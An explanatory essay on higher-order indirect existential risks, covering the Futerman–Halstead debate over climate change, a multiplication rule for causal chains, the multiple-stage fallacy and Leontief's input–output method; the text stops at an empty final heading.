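# Higher-order indirect risks and the limits of simple causal analysis

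## Direct risks, indirect risks and the argument about higher orders

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Researchers usually list hazards, such as nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and climate change, and estimate how likely each is to cause such a catastrophe. A hazard might cause one directly, or indirectly by setting off other events that have effects of their own. The risks several steps down such a sequence are higher-order indirect risks. Researchers disagree about how large these risks are, and about whether anyone can analyse them by tracing causes to their effects one at a time.

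Suppose that a severe drought ruins the harvest in a region that exports grain. Food prices rise abroad, and in one importing country the rise sets off unrest. The shaken government goes to war with a neighbour, nuclear powers join in, and humanity never recovers. The war poses a direct risk, because no further event stands between it and the catastrophe. The drought poses an indirect risk, because it contributes only through other events. The order of an indirect risk is the number of intermediate steps between the cause and the final harm. Unrest is a first-order indirect risk because it has one intermediate step, the war. Food prices are second-order, and the drought is third-order, with prices, unrest and war in between. Some writers call direct effects "first-order", which raises every number by one.

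The story as told is a chain, a single sequence of causes and effects without branches or loops. An actual food crisis would be messier. Expensive grain might bankrupt importers, whose banks then fail, while the government loses the tax revenue it needs to keep order. When each failure can set off several others like this, the result is a cascade. Exporting countries might ban grain sales because prices are rising, which raises prices further and prompts more bans. This is a feedback loop, a causal path that returns to its starting point. Feedback loops can amplify a shock, as here, or dampen it, as when high prices lead farmers elsewhere to plant more. A threshold is a level above which part of a system fails or changes state. For example, a city may put up with more expensive bread until the price passes a certain level, and then riot. Systemic risk arises from the connections between harvests,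 traders, banks and governments, so an inspector of any one of them would miss it.

Disaster researchers and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change use a second set of terms, which sort the contributors to a risk by their role. The drought is the hazard, the harmful event. The importing country's lack of grain reserves is a vulnerability, a weakness that the hazard acts on. Its dependence on grain from that one region is its exposure, which brings the hazard into contact with the vulnerability. The export bans are a response, which in this case increases the risk.

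### Where the idea comes from

Social scientists worried about remote effects long before anyone studied existential risk. In 1871 the economist Carl Menger considered what would happen if the diseases that quinine treats disappeared. Quinine would lose its use, and then so would the cinchona bark it comes from, the trees, the tools and the specialised labour. Menger called the goods further back in production "goods of higher order". The American sociologist Robert K. Merton treated the subject systematically in 1936 in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He listed five reasons why actions have unforeseen results, which are ignorance; errors of analysis (including reliance on habits that worked in the past); immediate interests that crowd out long-term ones; basic values that require an action whatever its eventual results; and predictions that defeat themselves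 because people act to prevent what they fear. Merton declined to conclude from this that social planning as a whole can or cannot work. The argument about higher orders relies mostly on the first reason, ignorance, and comes closer to the general verdict that he avoided.

Within the study of existential risk, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, made the case for indirect paths. They presented the work at a Cambridge conference in 2016 and first published it in 2018. Their complaint was that the field looked for discrete events that could finish humanity off within a short time. An event of that sort is sufficient for the outcome, they pointed out, but it is not necessary, since duller processes could converge on the same end over a longer period. They wrote existential risk as a product:

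Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Taken literally, the formula means that halving a vulnerability reduces risk as much as halving the hazard, and that a hazard with no exposure poses no risk at all. In one of their examples, AI surveillance might stop a rogue group from engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian regime repress its people, or reveal the location of hidden nuclear weapons and so weaken deterrence. They suggest that indirect paths may be more likely than direct ones. This is a conjecture, and the formula doesn't support it because it has no term for the length of a path.

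In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord addressed this with the concept of a risk factor. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *existential risk factor* defines this as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and calls anything that reduces it a security factor. A risk factor need not be the immediate cause of a catastrophe. Ord borrowed the method from global health, where researchers count illness by disease but also estimate how much illness would vanish if nobody smoked. He estimated total existential risk this century at about one in six and thought that ending great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of it, or about 1.7 percentage points.

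Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the history of the field into three overlapping waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people outgrow their biological limits. The second came with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and its interest in the very long term. The third grew out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and focuses on global systems. The "boring apocalypses" chapter is one of the third wave's early texts.

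### Futerman's argument

Gideon Futerman, who researches how solar geoengineering might raise or lower existential risk, used the concerns of the third wave to argue against a style of analysis common in the second. He made the argument in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam and posted the script in November 2022 as *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, under the forum name Deogin. In this style, which he calls the simple approach, researchers treat hazards as more or less independent, look for an identifiable route from each one to extinction, and rely on forecasts, toy models and thought experiments. Researchers who take the complex approach study the interconnected system as a whole, expect danger to come from its fragility, and give vulnerabilities, exposures and responses at least as much attention as hazards.

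His argument about higher orders takes up only a few paragraphs of the talk. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. An analyst who takes the simple approach checks whether a hazard could cause an existential catastrophe directly, or could contribute substantially to something else that would. If neither holds, the analyst concludes that the hazard is not a major risk. Futerman's example is John Halstead's long report on climate change.
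2. The analyst could go further and examine second-order risks, then third-order and fourth-order ones.
3. By the time the analyst reaches the nth order, a "mechanistic, predictable worldview simply cannot deal with that complexity".
4. The analyst cannot drop the higher orders on the ground that direct risks are much larger. Work on complex networks, volcanic eruptions and the ship that blocked the Suez Canal all suggest to Futerman that indirect effects may outweigh direct ones.
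5. The simple approach is therefore incomplete. It is not wrong, and Futerman compares it to Newtonian physics: progress comes more easily with it, and it leaves things out.

He recommends only that researchers and funders support both approaches. Ord replied under the post and agreed that the field should have both.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that mechanistic analysis fails at nth order, which Futerman does little to defend. He tells his audience that he cannot fully prove the picture of the world behind it, and he introduces the script as a conversation starter that is mostly a synthesis of other people's work. The claim could mean that the paths become too numerous for anyone to estimate in practice, in which case better data and bigger models would extend the analysis to higher orders. It could also mean that the future of such a system is undefined, so that no amount of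 research would help. Futerman's wording is closer to the second, stronger reading, but the first is enough to support the conclusion that the simple approach is incomplete.

The claim that nobody can follow higher-order effects is also somewhat in tension with the claim that they may exceed the direct ones, because somebody has to measure an effect to know that it is large. Futerman could reply that people can trace the damage from a blocked canal afterwards even if they could not have predicted it, and can sometimes measure a total without knowing the paths that produced it. But this kind of evidence comes from cases where investigators did manage to follow the effects in hindsight, and it does not establish how far they could have followed them in advance.

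Futerman's argument is stronger when he accuses the effective altruist community of inconsistency. Many of its members worry that an AI system might pass a threshold beyond which it rapidly improves itself, with dangerous results that nobody can specify. They take that worry seriously without a detailed mechanism, and Futerman thinks they should do the same for other risks. The comparison shows that a risk can deserve attention before anyone has traced its path, but it does not help in deciding how much attention.

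### When no single event is the direct cause

In an exchange with Halstead below the talk, Futerman said that he would reject the language of direct and indirect risk altogether. In the first of his two examples, a nuclear war kills everyone but one person, who then trips on a rock and falls off a cliff. He asked whether the rock was the direct existential risk. He conceded that the case is absurd, because one survivor could not have saved the species anyway.

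In the second, better example, a deadly pandemic spreads only because of international trade. Governments respond by cutting transport, which, together with climate change, causes a worldwide famine. Neither the pandemic nor the famine would have ended humanity alone, but together they do. Futerman asks which of the two was the direct risk.

The terms are hard to apply to this case because the pandemic acts along two paths, not a single chain. On one path it kills people with nothing in between, which gives it order zero. On the other it acts through transport cuts and famine, which gives it order two. Trade is the exposure that lets the pathogen reach everyone, not an event in the sequence. An analyst can fix the vocabulary by applying "direct" and "indirect" to paths instead of causes. But then the question of whether pandemics are a direct existential risk no longer has a yes-or-no answer,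 and an analyst who studies the disease path and the famine path separately will find that neither leads to extinction.

### One total for every order

*Existential Risk is a single category*, a forum post on the same confusion, proposes a different remedy. It starts from the point that existential risk is defined by its outcome, whatever the cause. In its example, nuclear weapons cause a partial collapse of civilisation, and an extremist group then ends the world with an engineered virus. The post argues that there is no good answer to whether this is nuclear risk or bioterrorism, and that nobody needs one, because what matters is how much each factor adds to existential risk of any form. On this view, people should ask how much climate change contributes to existential risk instead of whether it "is" one. The answer then covers effects of every order, and the idea that first-order and nth-order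 effects differ in kind seems to come from sorting risks by cause.

Under this proposal, the contributions of different factors can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose the sequence of war, collapse and virus has a probability of 1%, and removing either nuclear weapons or the virus would prevent it. Each then contributes the full 1%, so the two contributions add up to 2%. The sum exceeds the total because each contribution measures how much removing that factor would reduce the risk, and removing either one would prevent the same catastrophe. This measure therefore doesn't divide existential risk into separate shares, one for each hazard.

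Commenters raised two objections. The first was that a policy against climate change might slow economic growth, leave societies less able to cope with losses, and so raise existential risk overall. The writer agreed and said this supported the argument, because someone who looks only at "risk from climate change" would record an improvement and miss the harm. The second objection, which is harder to answer, was that science works by isolating factors and that direct effects are much easier to reason about. The writer answered that people can still isolate factors as long as they do not ignore part of what a factor does. The critic replied that nobody can look more than fifty years ahead without ignoring something.

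The single-category view is right that direct and indirect risks do not differ in kind. If two interventions each lower the probability of extinction by the same amount, it makes no difference that one works directly and the other through five intermediaries. Futerman in effect agrees, since he wants people to speak of "risk" and its contributors instead of "risks". When Halstead pressed him for a figure, he said that climate change might add anything from less than 0.01 to 2 percentage points to total existential risk, which he put somewhere between 0.01% and 10%. He added that he had little confidence in such numbers. The quantity he was estimating is well defined, but his upper bound for climate change's contribution is at least 200 times his lower one. His argument holds up best as a claim about what people can know, without implying that remote effects are a special kind of effect.

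### How the cut sets the order

Before anyone can count the steps between a cause and a harm, there has to be a direction to count in, and probabilities alone do not supply one. The forum discussion *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* opens with a short proof. Say that Y is a risk factor for X if Y makes X more likely:

Pr(X | Y) > Pr(X)

By the definition of conditional probability, this holds exactly when Pr(X and Y) > Pr(X) × Pr(Y). That condition is symmetric in X and Y, so X also raises the probability of Y. In the drought story, news of a war raises the probability that bread had become expensive beforehand, although the war did not cause the price increase.

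One reply traced the problem to the notion of causality and used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's idea that a cause is something one could manipulate to change something else. A bread subsidy might reduce unrest, but a curfew that reduced unrest would not make bread cheaper, so the causation runs from prices to unrest. The reply added that what counts as a "factor" still depends on the task. Someone working on pandemic policy treats great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan treats bioterrorism as one.

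Even with the direction settled, the number of steps depends on how finely the analyst cuts the chain. The drought was third-order when the steps were food prices, unrest and war. Here is the same history in more detail:

drought → failed harvest → export ban → dearer grain → dearer bread → protests → police shootings → fall of the government → civil war → foreign intervention → war between states → catastrophe

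Now the drought is a tenth-order risk. A historian could shorten the chain to "drought, war, catastrophe" and make it first-order, but the danger would be the same. Suppose that one such drought in ten leads to unrest, always by raising food prices. An analyst who adds prices as a separate step might find that they rise sharply after half of these droughts and that unrest follows a fifth of those rises. Half of a fifth is a tenth, so the extra step raises the order by one without changing the probability.

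A risk's order also depends on where the causal chain ends. Futerman counts the collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, so a nuclear war that causes such a collapse is a direct risk. For someone who counts only extinction or permanent loss, the collapse is an intermediate step and the same war is first-order. Halstead, defending his report, mentioned a path from climate change through civil conflict and political instability to war between states. Futerman replied that pathways like this were first-order and second-order. The path is second-order if the war is the final harm, but third-order if it is followed through to an existential catastrophe, which is already past the point where the simple approach supposedly stops.

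The number of steps in a causal chain depends on how finely an analyst divides it, so general claims about "nth-order" effects are hard to sustain. Predictability cannot depend on n as such. A nuclear explosion destroys a city through a long series of physical events, from splitting atoms to falling walls, and physicists can calculate the result rather well, but most forecasters fail to predict the single step from unrest to war. The claim that indirect effects outweigh direct ones has the same weakness, because dividing the chain more finely reclassifies direct harm as indirect without changing the total. A feedback loop also has no fixed order, since the cycle of export bans and rising prices can repeat any number of times before riots begin.

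Futerman's argument doesn't depend on counting the links in a causal chain. The drought's effects are hard to trace because many other things influence each stage, some of the effects feed back on their causes, and evidence for several of the links is thin. Long chains often have these features, which is why "nth order" serves as a rough label for them, but short chains can have them too. His talk contains a better picture, which he credits to Anders Sandberg, in which the risks form a network. The complex approach suits hazards in the densely connected core. Further out, analysts need to study how a few hazards compound one another, and at the outer edge, where there are few connections, analysing each hazard separately works well. How much the simple approach misses then depends on how much of the total risk is in the core. Futerman suspects that people's views on this come more from their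 basic assumptions than from evidence.

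## Estimating a single causal chain

To estimate how much a drought adds to the risk of an existential catastrophe, an analyst can start with one causal path and set aside the rest of the network. They list the events along the path, estimate how much each event raises the probability of the next, and multiply these increases together.

*Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe* (MichaelA, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2020) points out that it is too vague to say that bioengineering could lead to extinction, or even to a new pathogen and then a pandemic. A new pathogen may never cause a pandemic, and a pandemic may stop well short of extinction. In the paper's more detailed chain, researchers develop hazardous information, the information spreads, someone uses it, people are harmed, civilisation collapses, and humanity fails to recover. An analyst can estimate how likely each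 step is, and anyone trying to reduce the risk can look for the step that is easiest to block, perhaps with better laboratory security or with seed banks that help survivors farm again.

### The multiplication rule

Take the first two links of the drought story. Call the drought A, a sharp rise in food prices B, and unrest C. Each of them either happens or does not. The rise in probability at each link is the difference that one event makes to the next:

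r₁ = Pr(B | A) − Pr(B | not A)

r₂ = Pr(C | B) − Pr(C | not B)

The rule needs two assumptions. The drought must affect unrest only through food prices, and the events must have no hidden common cause. The probability of unrest in a drought year is then

Pr(C | A) = Pr(C | not B) + r₂ × Pr(B | A)

Unrest has some probability even when food is cheap, and expensive food adds r₂ to it in the proportion of drought years in which prices rise. The same equation holds for a year without drought, with "not A" in place of A. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the term Pr(C | not B) and leaves

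Pr(C | A) − Pr(C | not A) = r₂ × [Pr(B | A) − Pr(B | not A)] = r₁ × r₂

To add a link from unrest to war, the analyst treats the path from drought to unrest as one link with a rise of r₁ × r₂ and repeats the argument. Longer chains work the same way.

Suppose, for illustration, that food prices rise sharply in half of all drought years and in a fifth of other years, so drought raises the probability of a sharp price rise by 0.3. Suppose also that unrest has a probability of 30% after a sharp price rise and 10% otherwise, an increase of 0.2. Unrest then has a probability of 20% in a drought year and 14% in other years. The difference of 0.06 is the product of the two increases, 0.3 × 0.2. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 instead would overstate the drought's contribution. That product is the probability that a drought year brings both a price rise and unrest, but both can also happen without a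 drought.

Now let unrest raise the probability of a war between nuclear powers by 0.1, and let such a war raise the probability of an existential catastrophe by 0.05. For the whole chain,

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0003

A drought would therefore add 3 in 10,000 to the probability of catastrophe. If a drought has a 10% chance of occurring, drought contributes a tenth of that amount, or 3 in 100,000, to total risk.

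Both assumptions can fail. The first fails when a path skips a step, and MichaelA and colleagues add three such shortcuts to their diagram. The scientists who develop a pathogen may release it themselves, so the information never has to spread. The pathogen may escape by accident, so nobody has to decide to use it. A bad enough event may also kill everyone without a period of collapse first. An analyst who leaves out these shortcuts will underestimate the risk. MichaelA and colleagues also warn that their diagrams do not capture feedback loops or interactions between risks.

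The second assumption fails when, for example, a corrupt government both lets the grain reserves run down and provokes its citizens. Expensive food and unrest then tend to occur together even if neither causes the other, and an analyst who estimates r₂ from the historical correlation will overestimate it.

### Errors along the chain

Nobody knows figures like these exactly. Suppose each of the four rises is typically too high or too low by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of links, so four links double it, and the result may be wrong by a factor of 3² = 9. The estimate of 0.0003 then stands for a range from about 0.00003 to 0.0027. If all four errors point the same way, nothing cancels, the factor is 3⁴ = 81, and the range is from about 0.000004 to 0.024. This is a real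 worry when one person supplies all the figures, because someone who thinks societies are fragile will tend to overestimate every link, and someone who thinks they are robust will tend to underestimate them.

Uncertainty also raises the expected result. Suppose each rise is equally likely to be three times the analyst's guess or a third of it. The average of 3 and 1/3 is 5/3, so across four independent links the expected result is (5/3)⁴, or about 7.7, times the product of the guesses. Anyone acting on the estimate should care about this expected value of about 0.0023 rather than the 0.0003 that comes from multiplying the guesses.

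Even so, a single chain cannot amplify a change in probability. No rise can be larger than 1, so the product cannot exceed the smallest rise. In the example, the rise at the last link is 0.05, so no change to the weather, the grain market or the importing country's politics could push the total above that. A large indirect risk therefore needs many chains at once, interactions between them, or a much greater harm at the end than at the start. The last can matter a great deal. If the drought kills 100,000 people directly and the chain adds 0.0003 to the probability that all eight billion people die, the chain adds 2.4 million expected deaths.

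### Halstead's estimate for climate change

*Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2023) is the fullest application of this kind of reasoning to a single hazard. Halstead wrote the report, which is more than 400 pages long, as part of the research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and Futerman was already criticising it in 2022. Halstead first considers whether heat, floods and failed harvests could end humanity by themselves, and struggles to get that risk above 1 in 100,000. He reasons that if climate change is a large existential risk, it must be an indirect one, and that the only indirect effect that looks big enough is a war between great powers.

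Halstead considers four ways in which warming might lead to such a war: disputes over shared rivers, economic damage, civil conflict and mass migration. He gives little weight to the rivers, because the only outright war over water on record took place about 4,500 years ago between two Mesopotamian cities, whereas states signed more than 3,600 water treaties between the years 805 and 1984. He finds it most plausible that warming would damage farming, which would cause civil conflict and then war between states. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025) likewise traces an indirect path through economic insecurity and migration to anything from strikes to interstate war. It uses "direct" for violence over scarce resources, which would include the water wars that Halstead discounts.

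Most of the evidence concerns the step from warming to civil conflict, and researchers disagree sharply about it. In 2009 the economist Marshall Burke and colleagues projected that warming would raise the incidence of African civil war by about half by 2030, even with strong economic growth and continued democratisation. The incidence fell by 40% at the fifth percentile, the favourable end of their projections. By Halstead's account, the number of African civil conflicts that killed more than 1,000 people fell by about 50% between 2002 and 2008, while the continent warmed. The 2009 result also depends on counting only years in which a conflict killed at least 1,000 people. The effect is close to zero with a cut-off of 500 or 2,000, and it is hard to see why the effect of a bad harvest would appear only at a cut-off of 1,000.

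In 2015 Burke and two co-authors combined many studies and found that the risk of conflict between groups rises by about 11% for each standard deviation of warming. Halstead thinks this is at least double the true figure, mainly because positive results are more likely to be published, and he prefers 5%. He assumes eight standard deviations of warming by 2100, or roughly 5°C, and a baseline of 5,000 battle deaths a year in Africa. If deaths rise in proportion to risk, they reach about 9,400 a year using Burke's estimate and 7,000 using Halstead's. Halstead himself gives 40,000 and 6,000, which do not follow from his inputs. All of these totals are far below the more than one million deaths on the roads each year.

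Part of this dispute is about the assumptions behind the multiplication rule. Poor countries have more civil wars, and many poor countries are hot, so poverty could be a common cause that makes heat look dangerous. Burke and his co-authors refuse to correct for this by comparing countries with similar incomes. Warming may cause conflict by making people poorer, and holding income fixed would then hide the effect they want to measure. Halstead accepts this problem but thinks it is small if other evidence suggests that climate has only a minor influence on income. The sign of the link is also in some doubt. Halstead cites one global study in which higher temperatures went with more civil conflict in poor countries and less in the world as a whole, though neither result was statistically significant, and another in which droughts led to more democracy.

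Still, in a survey of experts that included Burke and one of his main critics, most attributed around 10% of civil conflict risk so far to climate, and almost nobody ranked climate as the most important cause.

There is much less evidence for the later links. Interstate war has become so rare that researchers have mostly studied civil conflict. Halstead finds some evidence that countries in the middle of a civil conflict get into more military disputes with other states. He can imagine climate change adding to tension between India and Pakistan or India and China, but he finds it hard to see how it could be an important driver of war between the United States and either Russia or China. For the last step, from great-power war to existential catastrophe, he relies on Ord's estimate and on one by the researcher Stephen Clare, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe due to such a war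 this century at 1% to 2%.

Halstead's best guess for the indirect existential risk from climate change is on the order of 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. If great-power war contributes one or two percentage points of existential risk, as Clare estimates, Halstead's best guess implies that climate change accounts for at most a thousandth of that contribution, and his upper figure implies 5% to 10%. Applying the experts' 10% for civil conflict unchanged to great-power war would put the risk at or above 1 in 1,000. Halstead's low estimate therefore depends heavily on his judgement that the 10% does not carry over, and this step is the least researched part of the path.

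He writes that reliable figures are extremely difficult to produce and that there is "essentially no literature" on many of the questions. He also worries that a number can anchor readers even when the model behind it is poor, and he conceded to Futerman that he does not find causal chains like this one very understandable. He published figures anyway because people who refuse to quantify still make judgements about size, and a model lets others see which judgement they disagree with.

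Ord advises working directly on relations between the great powers. The multiplication rule supports this, other things being equal. In the drought example, cutting the probability of the drought by ten percentage points reduces existential risk by 0.00003, while cutting the probability of the nuclear war by the same amount reduces it by 0.005, about 167 times as much. The early intervention can still be the better choice if it costs far less or if the drought contributes to many other causal chains. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours similarly advises people to work on the final threats unless one upstream problem is making many of them worse in different ways. In his reply to Futerman, Ord also recommended starting with as simple a model as possible and adding complexity only to fix a glaring fault, partly because other people can check a simple model in less time than its author spent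 on it.

### Competing figures

Halstead's is the lowest of several estimates. Ord's is 1 in 1,000 for the next hundred years. 80,000 Hours starts from a direct extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 and guesses that the indirect contribution is at most ten times larger. In his exchange with Halstead, Futerman cited superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, who gave a 1% probability that climate change would be a necessary but not sufficient cause of human extinction by 2100. Futerman is somewhat sceptical of such forecasts.

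| Who | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead | about 1 in 100,000, hard to get above 1 in 1,000 | existential catastrophe through indirect effects |
| Ord | 1 in 1,000 | existential catastrophe from climate change within 100 years |
| 80,000 Hours | at most about 1 in 1,000 | contribution to other existential risks |
| Superforecasters | 1 in 100 | extinction by 2100 that would not have happened without climate change |
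| Futerman | from below 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 | addition to total risk, with civilisational collapse included |

The top of Futerman's range is 2,000 times Halstead's best guess. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since Futerman's chain can stop at the collapse of civilisation, while Halstead's has to go on to extinction or a permanent loss. If one collapse in ten were permanent, Futerman's upper figure of two percentage points would shrink to 0.2 on Halstead's definition. The remaining factor of 200 would have to come from different beliefs about the world. But Futerman's range also extends low enough to include Halstead's best guess, so he is more doubtful of that low estimate than confident in a high one.

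Halstead told Futerman that in 2016 he was much more worried about climate change than the average researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He became less worried after reading the research on impacts, and because emissions now look likely to be lower. Current policies once seemed to imply about 4°C of warming. By the time of his report, the most likely figure was 2.7°C, with a 5% chance of 4°C, and he put the chance of 6°C, once above 10%, at well below 1%. These changes all concern the start of the chain, so they lower the estimate whatever one believes about the later links. They don't resolve the uncertainty about those links, such as how a food crisis leads to war.

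### Vivid stories and long lists of stages

A story about a chain of events can seem more probable than it is because of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. Each added detail can only make the whole scenario less probable. The longer version of the drought story had eleven links, including police shootings, a civil war and foreign intervention. Even if each event had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the full sequence would have a probability of under 9%.

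Analysts who know about this error can overcorrect. In *the multiple stage fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how someone can get a low probability for almost any event by breaking it into stages, giving each stage a probability, and multiplying. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination. Trump won it, but at even odds for each, the probability of doing all six was 1 in 64, or less than 2%.

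Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one is conditional on all the earlier stages having happened. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* applies this test to Silver's estimate. Once Trump had passed the first four stages, Silver's figures still gave him only a 50% chance at each of the last two, or 25% for both. But a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chances at the fifth should go up. On this account, the low initial forecast may have been reasonable, and the mistake was in the figures for the later stages.

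How much this matters depends on what the stages have in common. Suppose a country's institutions are equally likely to be fragile or robust, and nobody can tell which. Each of four stages towards war has a probability of 0.9 in a fragile country and 0.1 in a robust one. An analyst who estimates each stage separately will give it a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the four gives about 6%. The true probability is about 33%, because a fragile country has about a 66% chance of going through all four stages and a robust one has almost none. This is another hidden common cause, but here it makes the estimate too low.

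People also avoid extreme numbers. If the true probability is 0.9 at each of ten stages and a cautious analyst writes 0.8 for each, the product falls from 35% to 11%. Yudkowsky added that sceptics will be tempted to list more stages. He cited as an egregious case a post by jefftk that estimated the odds that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk accepted that people can misuse the method.

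The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite problem, in which listing alternative routes to an outcome can make it look too likely. Ten independent routes with a probability of 1% each give a total of about 10%. Someone who finds 1% uncomfortably precise and writes 5% for each will get about 40%. A critic who wants climate change to look dangerous can exaggerate the risk this way as easily as a sceptic can understate it by listing stages.

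Halstead's path has only three or four links, so the number of stages cannot have lowered his estimate much. A more serious difficulty is that the probability of each link must be conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose warming has already ruined enough harvests to start civil wars across South Asia. In that future, adaptation has failed and governments are weaker than he expects, so a war between states is more likely than the present record suggests. The probability of such a war should be estimated under those conditions, and nobody has data on them.

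### Too few paths, and too tidy

Futerman's main complaint was that Halstead's pathways were "too simple and defined". He listed other ways climate change might contribute, including weaker government at every level, displacement, damage to ecosystems, and responses that make the wider system more fragile. He expected several of these to happen together and leave societies more vulnerable to everything else. Halstead answered that he had covered every cause of war the textbooks discuss and asked which ones he had missed.

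In terms of the multiplication rule, Futerman denies that climate change acts on each event only through the one before. A drought that raises food prices may also drain the treasury that would have paid for bread subsidies and distract the diplomats who would have calmed a border dispute. Suppose the drought doubles the rise at each of the last three links in the earlier example, to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. It then adds at least 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0024 to the probability of catastrophe, eight times the original figure, even though the chain contains no new events. An analyst can include such effects once someone has proposed them, but cannot estimate links that nobody has thought of.

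Halstead countered that Futerman's reasoning proves too much. If climate change adds between 0.01 and 1 percentage point to existential risk through cascades, then so should the mispricing of water, antimicrobial resistance, bad monetary policy, housing regulation and the war on drugs, all of which he thinks do comparable economic damage. Doom would then be almost certain, he argued, and humanity would be unlikely to have survived this long. His full list has eleven items. At one percentage point each they add 11 points, which is alarming but far from certainty, and at 0.01 they add about a tenth of a point. The objection therefore has some force against the top of Futerman's range but almost none against the bottom.

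Futerman agreed that cascades are hard to understand, but he did not see why that should favour a low estimate. It doesn't favour a high one either. Halstead's 1 in 100,000 is a guess about the paths he examined, and anyone who thinks the remaining paths add much more risk needs a way to estimate their total without listing each one.

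## Adding up effects of every order

A drought can start far more causal chains than any research team could study one by one. If every event has five effects, the drought starts 5 chains with one link, 25 with two, 625 with four and nearly ten million with ten. In a large class of systems, called linear systems, researchers can account for effects of every order without listing the chains. A system is linear if a shock twice as large always has twice the effect and the effects of separate shocks add up.

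### Rounds instead of chains

The solution is to keep one running total for each part of the system and ignore the path by which each loss arrived. Suppose a drought destroys some grain. In the first round, the analyst works out what this costs each industry, such as milling or baking, and in the second, what those losses cost each industry in turn. A bakery that runs short of flour sells less bread whether the trouble began on a farm or at a mill, so the analyst can combine all the chains that reach bakeries into one figure before the next round. In an economy of 100 industries, 100 million four-link chains start from any one industry, but the analyst needs only 10,000 numbers, one for the effect of each industry on every industry, including itself.

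This is the input–output method of the economist Wassily Leontief. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1973), which gave him the Nobel prize for it, dates the outline to the 1930s and the first comprehensive version to 1941. In his prize lecture, *Structure of the World Economy* (1973), Leontief gave the example of the chemical industry, which uses coal directly as a raw material and indirectly through the electricity it uses. The method starts with a table of what each industry buys from every other. Dividing an industry's purchases by its output gives its input coefficients, which Leontief compared to cooking recipes.

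In symbols, let d be the list of direct effects, with one figure for each industry. Let A be a table, or matrix, of knock-on effects, in which the entry in row i and column j is the loss in industry i that follows from a loss of 1 in industry j. Multiplying d by A gives the first-order effects, multiplying by A again gives the second-order effects, and the total is

x = d + Ad + A²d + A³d + …

Everything after the first term is A times the whole sum. Therefore

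x = d + Ax, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The endless series has become a set of simultaneous equations, one for each industry, and the analyst can solve them without counting orders. Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse. As Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019), in *Production Networks*, explain, each of its entries adds up the routes of every length from one industry to another. These include routes that go round a feedback loop any number of times, so it doesn't matter that a loop has no fixed order.

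After a few rounds the losses usually settle into a stable pattern, with each round a fixed multiple of the one before. That multiple is the largest eigenvalue of A. The total is finite if the eigenvalue is below 1 in size, but at 1 or above the effects of a lasting shock never die out. In Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi's model economy it is always below 1, because every industry spends part of its revenue on labour and only the rest on other industries' goods. There is no similar guarantee that a riot or war sets off fewer than one further event on average.

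### One sector, then two

In the simplest case there is only one sector and A is a single number. If each unit of loss causes another 0.6, the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The first four terms add up to 2.176, or 87% of the total, so an analyst who stopped at the third order would miss little.

| Further loss per unit of loss | Total | Share from direct effects and three further orders | Further orders needed to reach 90% |
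|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 87% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% | 21 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19% | 44 |

With a knock-on of 0.9, the same analyst misses about two thirds of the total, although each order is smaller than the last. The total also becomes very sensitive to the estimated knock-on. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total, and few surveys could detect a difference that small.

For two sectors, take farming and food processing, and let

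A = [0.2, 0.3; 0.4, 0.1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first column means that a loss of 1 in farming costs farming another 0.2, perhaps through lost seed and fodder, and costs food processing 0.4. The second column means that a loss of 1 in processing costs farming 0.3, because farmers lose buyers, and costs processing itself 0.1. A drought now takes 1 from farming. The two totals must satisfy

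farming = 1 + 0.2 × farming + 0.3 × processing

processing = 0.4 × farming + 0.1 × processing

The solution is a total loss of 1.5 in farming and 0.67 in processing, or 2.17 together. Adding up the losses round by round gives the same answer more slowly. After the initial loss of 1, the next four rounds add 0.6, 0.28, 0.144 and 0.071. Each is about half the one before because the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 0.5.

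The column sums also put bounds on the total loss. A loss of 1 in farming causes losses of 0.6 across all sectors in the next round, and a loss of 1 in processing causes 0.4. The combined total must therefore lie between 1.67 and 2.5, the one-sector answers for 0.4 and 0.6. An analyst who didn't have the matrix entries could still set the ceiling of 2.5 by knowing that a loss of 1 in any sector causes at most 0.6 in the next round.

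### The cost of stopping early

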